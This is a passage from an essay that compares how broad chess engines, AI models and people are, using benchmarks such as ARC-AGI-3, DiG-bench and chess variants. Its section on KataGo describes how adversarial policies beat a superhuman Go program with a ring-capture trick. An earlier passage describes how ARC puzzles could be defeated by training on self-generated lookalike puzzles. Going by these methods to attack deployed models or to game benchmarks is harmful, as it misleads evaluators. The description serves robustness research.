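DeepMind tried to make the family of environments much wider. In XLand (2021), the project that ranked agents by percentile, agents move through simulated three-dimensional worlds and receive goals such as bringing two objects together. DeepMind trained them on about 3.4 million tasks, which combined 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. The agents made some progress on nearly all the new generated tasks and on some games designed by people, such as hide and seek. The training program kept changing which tasks it chose as the agents progressed, so the experiment doesn't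 give a simple count of how many tasks were necessary.

A successor in 2023 had more than 10^40 possible tasks and did vary the number used in training. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million. Without further changes to its network, the best agent also improved over repeated attempts at hand-designed tasks about as quickly as human players. But all these tasks use the same physics and a small stock of objects and rules, many fewer than a kitchen has. The number of legal chess positions is also larger than 10^40.

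Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a fairly sharp threshold in a setting simple enough to analyse. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict numbers. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to 16 inputs with their weighted sums, slightly blurred by noise, and had to predict the next sum. There are two good strategies:

- Work out which of the training tasks fit the examples, and predict from those. This is the best possible strategy on the training tasks and a poor one on any others.
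- Assume that the weights could be anything, with small values likelier than large ones. This works on new tasks too.

With few training tasks, the network behaved as if it followed the first strategy. Beyond roughly 16,000 tasks, it switched to the second and could handle weights it had not seen in training. There are infinitely many possible lists of weights, and even a coarse grid with ten values for each weight would have 100 million points. The network therefore needed only enough tasks to make the general rule a better choice than memory, which was far fewer than it would take to cover the family in the sense of a covering number.

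The closest recent evidence is less controlled and comes from language models. The ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how a developer could make the puzzles useless as a test. The developer would have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, over and over. After millions of puzzles, every hidden test puzzle would resemble one the model had practised. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, perhaps by accident. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid although the prompt never mentioned colours. That suggests the model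 had seen a lot of ARC data, but it doesn't show how many puzzles a model needs.

Nobody can run these experiments on people, because evolution and childhood have already shaped them. In principle, the method could compare sets of environments instead of agents. We would train one learner on chess positions and an identical copy on errands, then see which needed more examples before it could easily handle new ones. If the copy trained on errands needed more, the person's environments would be more varied than the engine's in a fairly precise sense. Someone would first have to simulate the errands and score them. The maze results also suggest that either learner could need more examples for reasons that have little to do with breadth.

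### Drawing environments at random

A test that gives different agents the same environments avoids part of this difficulty, because the agents can be of any kind. The purest way to choose the environments is to leave it to chance. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the universal intelligence score into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. They draw each program one random bit at a time, which favours short programs much as the score's weights do, so the estimate is a plain average over N sampled programs:

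estimate = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

R is the reward that the agent collects in one trial of each program.

Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a language with eight symbols. The agent's recent actions go onto the program's input tape, and the program writes a reward and an observation onto its output tape. They added a symbol that produces random values, and they discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps between two moves. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

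Legg and Veness tested several learning programs. Apart from the random agent, the simplest records the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes. Three versions of Q-learning keep a table, as Legg and Hutter's table learner does. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, is a runnable approximation to AIXI that builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures in it. After 100,000 steps per environment, the scores rose in that order. The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of rewards and observations. In shorter trials, however, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model takes longer to learn, so trial length can also affect the ranking.

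Because each program has a twin with reversed rewards, Stockfish's expected score is exactly zero. Stockfish chooses a move from the position and doesn't use rewards, so it would act the same way in both programs and lose in one whatever it gained in the other. This is true even if one of the programs is chess, because its twin rewards losing. A grandmaster playing the twin would presumably learn after a few games to avoid checkmating the opponent.

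This supports the common view that chess engines are narrow, but not because they play only one game. The test measures whether an agent adapts to reward, so a fixed program that played a hundred different games perfectly would also score zero.

A program that contains the rules of chess would be far too long to appear in the sample of 10,000, where almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of programming language matters, but they tried only one. They are somewhat reassured that the first language they picked ranked the agents sensibly, which is fair, though "sensibly" here means in the order that researchers already expected.

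Also in 2011, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested people in randomly generated environments. According to Legg and Veness's description of the test, each environment had three, six or nine states. Randomly generated connections determined which state each action led to, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink its description. People did no better than simple Q-learning.

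If a test can't separate a person from a small table of numbers, either people are no broader than the table or the test misses what makes them broad. Almost everyone chooses the second explanation, since Q-learning with a table can't find city hall or hold a conversation. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns were to blame, because such patterns suit algorithms better than people. A world of random patterns has no objects, other people or familiar causes, so most of what a person knows is useless there. The result also fits Legg and Hutter's doubt about how well people would do in arbitrary environments.

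I think the second explanation is right. But once researchers reject a test because it ranks people too low, the remaining tests can't count as independent evidence that people rank high.

### Games that nobody has played before

Recent tests draw on environments that people find meaningful. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take up to seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

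According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers may rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and things fall. They avoid letters, numbers, and conventions like green for "go", and try not to imitate existing games. After the tutorial level, random play should almost never succeed, which excludes environments that reward every agent whatever it does.

The designers also check whether two games are too similar to count as separate, by asking whether a single program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If each game alone takes 1,000 lines, a joint solution of 1,000 lines or fewer suggests that they are too similar. This rule is close to the compromise of merging environments that one short program can handle, and its use shows that people can apply such a rule in practice.

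Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. They revised or left out games that failed this test. People tried 414 candidate games over the whole project. The selection rule guarantees the Foundation's claim that humans solve 100 percent of the games. A game that each person has only a 10 percent chance of solving would still have about a 26 percent chance of passing the test.

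The figures for individual people are much lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. People completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. A single person's competence set would therefore cover perhaps two fifths of these games. The human set covers all of them only if we take the best two players from a group.

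A machine's efficiency score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful person needed divided by the number the machine needed, then squared, with a cap for machines that beat the person. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. The human figure excludes people who gave up on the level, so 100 percent is a higher standard than the average person meets.

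At the launch, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78 percent by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

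| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The difference between the last two columns again raises the question of where an agent ends and its tools begin. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each move and had only notes to work from would also do worse. OpenAI made this complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved and long histories condensed, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard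 had got past the first.

The opposite worry is that people build their own knowledge of the games into the software. The Foundation hired researchers to write general software for three public games and then tried it on the other 22. In a variant of one of those games, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but in another the model still scored 0. The software had overfit to the few games the researchers knew, like the agents that trained on 100 CoinRun levels.

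Later software carries over better. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. Their software checks the program against the game so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 percent with ordinary coding tools and 99.2 percent with this software. The Foundation warns that public games don't measure generality, since anyone can study them in advance. But some prepared systems also do well on games their makers haven't seen. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The agents wrote confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files as they played.

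Stockfish can't read the test's grid, and even with an adapter it couldn't choose useful moves, whereas an ordinary person solves a fair number of the games. But the rule against imitating existing games had already given chess a weight of zero. If a studio admitted a game only when at least two of ten chess engines could finish it, its collection would consist of chess and perhaps a few close relatives, and it could report that engines solve 100 percent of the games.

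The designers kept only games that some people could solve, at a time when machines could solve almost none. This selection favoured humans, so the machine scores are more informative than the human ones. Within nine months a machine was completing all of the games, so on this class of environments the leading AI systems are now at least as broad as a typical person. Chess engines such as Stockfish are still narrow, but this is no longer true of machines in general.

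### Games that people made for themselves

Researchers can also choose environments from the games that people already enjoy. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a universal distribution consists mostly of games that no human would build or want to play. They propose weighting games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. Chess fits naturally in that class and has a fairly high weight. Hernández-Orallo, one of the co-authors, also helped run the 2011 test in random environments.

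Researchers chose popular games from Apple's App Store and from Steam, a shop for computer games, keeping those with high ratings that a player could learn within minutes. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 of them. Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes each. The best of seven AI models scored 8.5 percent of the human median, even though the game paused every second to give it time to compute. The models date from 2025, before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so current models would probably do better.

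The way they average the scores greatly affects specialists' results. They set the human median at 100 in every game, limit each score to between 1 and 10,000, and take the geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product of the 100 scores. Suppose a chess engine scores 10,000 at one game and 1 at the other 99. Its ordinary average is 101, slightly better than a typical person, but its geometric mean is 1.1. An agent that matches people in half the games and scores 1 in the rest gets 10, the same as one that reaches a tenth of the human level in all of them. The geometric mean rewards breadth much more than Legg and Hutter's average does, but how much more depends on the formula the designers chose.

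The selection again favours people. By definition, the class contains games that humans can learn and like, and the first 100 are casual games that take a few minutes. Ying and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to measure human-like general intelligence. But it skews a comparison between humans and chess engines, because the class contains the games humans are good at and only one, chess, that the engines are good at.

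Two minutes per game also leaves little room for practice, which is how people become good at chess. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether AI systems improve when they repeatedly play the same complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. As of July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from earlier games. An agent could do well in a wide range of new games without being able to improve through practice, so tests that use each environment only once can't measure this ability.

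### Finding the rules and following them

In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the ability to find out how an unfamiliar environment works, which is one part of coping with it. They built 70 games out of short strings of text, again without instructions. In one, the player has to discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, more than any other model tested on the whole set. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. But many of the human players came from puzzle communities, and a crowd has an advantage over a single model because only one of its members has to win each game. If we also take the best model for each game, the models together win 57.

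Battleday and colleagues chose games at the limit of what models could do, so the success rate partly reflects that choice. The rate also goes out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games when Zeng and colleagues ran it with the Schema software, and 19 without the software.

How an environment is presented also made a large difference here. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.4 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games at their launch. The games were different, but the results suggest that the coloured grid caused much of the difficulty. The number version of tic-tac-toe causes the same kind of difficulty.

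They also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on how to play. It then won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to find the rules for itself. So most of the difficulty was in discovering the rules rather than acting on them. Tests of unfamiliar games mainly compare how well agents discover rules. Stockfish can't do this, since its programmers supplied the rules of chess, and all of its strength is in choosing moves under those rules.

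## How chess engines and chess players do outside ordinary chess

Changing the rules of chess is a milder test than switching to an unfamiliar game. Legg and Hutter claimed that Kasparov would remain formidable after a rule change, while Deep Blue would be useless "without significant human intervention". IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, and nobody seems to have tested this on it. But programmers and players have since explored many chess variants, and how much human help an engine needs depends on which rule changes.

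### What an engine needs when a rule changes

Ordinary chess engines can play under some rule changes without being modified. One example is chess without castling, which Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, has campaigned for. The text that describes a position to an engine has a field for castling rights, and the user can leave it empty. Deep Blue could probably have played this variant too, since most long games reach a point where neither side can castle.

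Kramnik also co-wrote *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), which studies this variant and eight others. In one of them, pawns may also step sideways. Stockfish's code doesn't generate such moves, so a programmer would have to change it. Deep Blue generated moves in hardware, so it would probably have needed new chips.

Other variants change the goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) explains that Stockfish can't play Horde because Black isn't trying to give checkmate. The paper instead uses Fairy-Stockfish, a related engine with built-in support for variants.

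| Change to the rules | What Stockfish needs |
|---|---|
| No castling | A starting position without castling rights |
| Shuffled starting position (Chess960) | Special castling code, which it already has |
| Stalemate counts as a win | A change to how it scores the end of a game |
| Pawns may step sideways | New code for generating moves |
| Horde | A new goal, and code for a side without a king |

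New code lets an engine play a chess variant legally, but not necessarily well. Tomašev and colleagues estimated each piece's value in each variant and found that the values differ, so an evaluation network trained on ordinary chess would misjudge some positions. Searching ahead would partly make up for these misjudgments, but the engine would need retraining to reach full strength.

Legg and Hutter were therefore right about changes to how the pieces move or what counts as winning, but they overstated their claim about milder changes.

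### One learning algorithm, ten players

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, needs only the rules of a game and learns the rest by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to choose a move. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the results of the search and of the games.

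Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on each of their nine variants, using the same settings. They write that this simulates decades of human play within a day. The trained players used the newly permitted moves in a large share of their games, often several times in one game. Their strength is harder to judge because nobody else had mastered these variants. The researchers relied partly on Kramnik's judgement of the games and assumed that the ten trained players were about equally strong.

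The learning algorithm can therefore handle at least ten forms of chess, but each run produces a separate player for one of them. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), can learn a wider range of games. It learns its own model of how a game develops instead of searching with rules that a programmer supplied. It converts the board or screen into an internal state and predicts the consequences of possible moves from there. MuZero was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go and outperformed earlier systems on Atari video games. But DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game, so the MuZero that plays chess can't play Go.

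Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. They compare Alice, who memorises the routes she needs in a new town, with Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere in town. By this standard, MuZero's algorithm is much more general than Stockfish, regardless of which plays better chess. Its generality is still odd by human standards, because it learns each new game from scratch, whereas a grandmaster told that castling is now illegal keeps the rest of their chess knowledge.

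### A network that meets rules it never trained on

A trained network can sometimes cope with a new variant without retraining. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer on more than 500 million positions from ordinary online games, each labelled with Stockfish's top move. Their program outputs a move directly from the position, without search, and no code prevents illegal moves.

They first removed about 2.5 million positions that can only arise after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. When they tested the network on positions of this kind, at least 97 percent of its moves were legal. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were legal, but it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2 percent of the time. It had learned how the pieces move, but not how to play well with so many of them.

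Mészáros and colleagues then had it play full games, both in their own tournaments and on the chess site Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves in tournaments | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players it outranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 1178 | 8.4% |

These rates of legal moves are less impressive over a whole game. If errors are independent, the network would play 40 legal moves in a row in about 97 percent of ordinary games, 77 percent of Chess960 games and only 19 percent of Horde games. Still, it won 107 of its 500 tournament games of Horde against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish. It did better as Black, even though Black has a goal it had never seen. Its competence set therefore extends somewhat beyond its selection set. How far depends on whether the threshold is legal play, occasional wins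 or average human strength.

Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth of six in Chess960. Against opponents on Lichess, it did almost equally well in both. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays both games by searching, while people depend more on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If so, shuffling the pieces would weaken people's play more than Stockfish's. Their explanation is only a hypothesis, because they couldn't control who played the network on Lichess, and some of its opponents were bots.

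### How far a chess player's skill carries

Kasparov eventually played under altered rules. In 2020, at 57 and 15 years after retiring, he drew a game of Chess960 against Magnus Carlsen. He finished in the lower half of that tournament, but his opponents were active elite grandmasters. Other grandmasters have taken up chess without castling with little preparation. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match under that rule in December 2019, and a tournament in Chennai followed a month later. It seems fair to call strong players "formidable" after changes of this size.

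But chess experts lose some of their strength outside the openings they specialise in. In 2009, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess problems to experts who specialised in different openings. On problems from their own opening, the experts did about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

Psychologists had found a more extreme version of this in memory. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces and don't have better memories in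 general.

The original experiment had only three participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that strong players usually do remember random positions slightly better than weak players, probably because random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance. The advantage is much smaller than with real positions, so a weaker form of the original conclusion still holds. Most legal chess positions look strange to a chess player, so a master's large memory advantage applies to only a small fraction of them. A master can still work out a move in a strange position, but has to calculate more.

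The benefits of playing chess are hard to find outside the game. A 2016 analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined many studies and found that chess skill correlates with several mental abilities at about 0.24, which would explain roughly 6 percent of the differences between players. Even this correlation could arise because people who already have those abilities take up chess or do well at it. In 2006, Josef Unterrainer and colleagues found that chess players did better than non-players at a planning puzzle that involves moving coloured balls between pegs, but their 2011 follow-up found no difference.

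Experiments with school chess lessons are better evidence of whether learning chess improves other abilities. Giovanni Sala and Gobet reviewed 24 studies in 2016 and found that children who took chess lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than other children on tests of mathematics, reading and thinking. But few of the studies gave the other children an equally engaging activity, so the excitement of doing something new might explain the gain. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools with about 4,000 pupils. A year after the lessons ended, the children who had learned chess were no better at mathematics than the rest.

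Chess skill therefore seems fairly narrow in people too. It carries over to Chess960 but hardly at all to school mathematics. A grandmaster can also cook and find city hall, but learned those things separately. The human lead in breadth would be much smaller if we compared Stockfish with a grandmaster's chess skill alone rather than with everything the grandmaster can do.

### Positions that mislead strong engines

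Engines also have weaknesses within ordinary chess. In 2017, the Penrose Institute published a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, even though Black seems certain to win. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. Chess players call such a defensive set-up a fortress.

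Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, collected 53 positions of this type to test whether AlphaZero judges them correctly. A quickly trained version solved 3.64 percent. It solved 96.23 percent after training in which half of its games started from a collection of puzzle positions that included these, without being given the solutions. Its search and network could therefore handle fortresses, but ordinary self-play had hardly ever produced any.

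It did poorly on kinds of positions that were missing from its training. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17, chosen at random, it solved 88 percent of the test positions. When they tested it on the original Penrose position and its close variations, after training it only on the others, it solved 12 percent. The agents that practised on too few CoinRun levels had a similar problem, though here all the positions come from a single game.

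The fully trained version, with a hundred times as much search, solved 45 percent without special practice. Stockfish 15 solved 57 percent with 20 minutes per position. It also solved more than 99 percent of a set of Lichess puzzles chosen because they were harder for engines, but Stockfish had been used to verify their solutions. These figures describe engines from 2022 and 2023, and Stockfish has improved a good deal since then.

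According to Zahavy and colleagues, people can solve most of these puzzles even though they are weaker players than engines. But puzzle composers designed the positions to fool computers, so the engines' failure rate on them doesn't measure how often engines go wrong in real games. Someone could presumably collect positions that fool grandmasters but that Stockfish solves in a second.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players with different styles. For 55 percent of the positions, at least one member of the team found the solution, compared with 45 percent for ordinary AlphaZero. As with the groups of people who tried the ARC games, a team can be broader than its members, but someone then has to pick the right member. Their best automatic method for choosing a player kept only part of the gain.

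### A Go champion that loses to a weak opponent

The most striking failure of this kind comes from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

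The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that didn't search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well beyond human strength, the attacker won 95.7 percent of games. It still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million.

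Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting one weakness. Human experts have learned to exploit the same weakness and have beaten several top programs this way without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and a longer one, in which attacker and defender took turns improving over nine rounds. Both worked against the attacks KataGo had trained against. The researchers then trained new attackers.

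| Defence | Search steps per move | Wins for a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on examples, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker in the first row used a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other attackers used variations on the ring that look much the same to people. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a different type of neural network, and it too lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

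Since the opponent is part of the environment, KataGo has a value close to 1 against the best humans and close to 0 against an opponent that amateurs can beat. An agent's competence set can therefore have unexpected gaps even within one game. These results may not carry over to Stockfish, which searches differently and examines far more positions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect failures like these from AI in general. They call its intelligence "strange" because it combines superhuman ability with errors few people would make, and they argue that such errors alone don't show a lack of general intelligence. Such errors alone don't show that a system is narrow, either. KataGo is narrow because it plays only Go, and it would be just as narrow without its blind spots.

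### What a sample of games can reveal

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction f of a task distribution, by weight, and we test it in n environments drawn at random from that distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^n, which is below 5 percent when f is greater than about 3/n. If the agent succeeds in all of 1,000 such environments, we can therefore be fairly confident that it fails in less than 0.3 percent of the distribution.

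KataGo would very probably pass such a test if we drew its opponents from professional players. The test would never include Wang and colleagues' attacker, because no professional plays that way. A random sample thus measures the competence set's share of one distribution, while a search for weaknesses shows that gaps exist but not how large they are. Neither measures how large the set is across environments that nobody sampled, which would again require us to choose weights.

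We don't have to rely on sampling for Stockfish, because its public source code shows that it responds to positions only with chess moves and evaluations. This puts an upper limit on what it can do, except in environments that reward almost anything. We have no such code for people, but what they have already done, from building submarines to comforting friends, puts a lower limit on what they can do. To conclude that people are broader, we only have to show that their lower limit exceeds the engine's upper limit. This is easier than measuring exactly what either can do, although we still need weights to compare the limits.

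### General-purpose models at the chessboard

Language models can play chess and do almost everything else that people do in text. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of an exhibition chess tournament for language models (Chess.com, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*). By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the tables for both chess and Werewolf in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). Stockfish can't play Werewolf, a party game in which players work out from conversation who is lying.

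But these were contests between language models, and the standard of play was low. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Extra training on chess made a small open model, Qwen3-8B, nearly as good as much larger ones. This suggests the larger models are weak at least partly because they have had too little training on chess.

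ChessBench (2026), a ranking from July, attributes the problem to models losing track of the board. Each model's coherence score falls when this happens, for example when it moves one piece through another. Anyone who has learned the rules, including a child, scores about 1.

| Model | Coherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 |
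| o3 | 0.716 |

The models in this ranking played like novices, but they improved sharply when software kept track of the board for them. Mészáros and colleagues' much smaller network receives the complete position before every move, which may be one reason it rarely makes illegal moves. As with the ARC games, a good part of the score depends on how the agent receives information about the environment. Laboratories have released stronger models since July, which may well score higher.

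Skill at chess and breadth therefore vary separately. Claude Fable 5 comes fourth in this table, behind GPT-5.4, but with suitable software it did almost perfectly on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A system that plays chess need not be narrow, and most people are broad even though they play chess badly.
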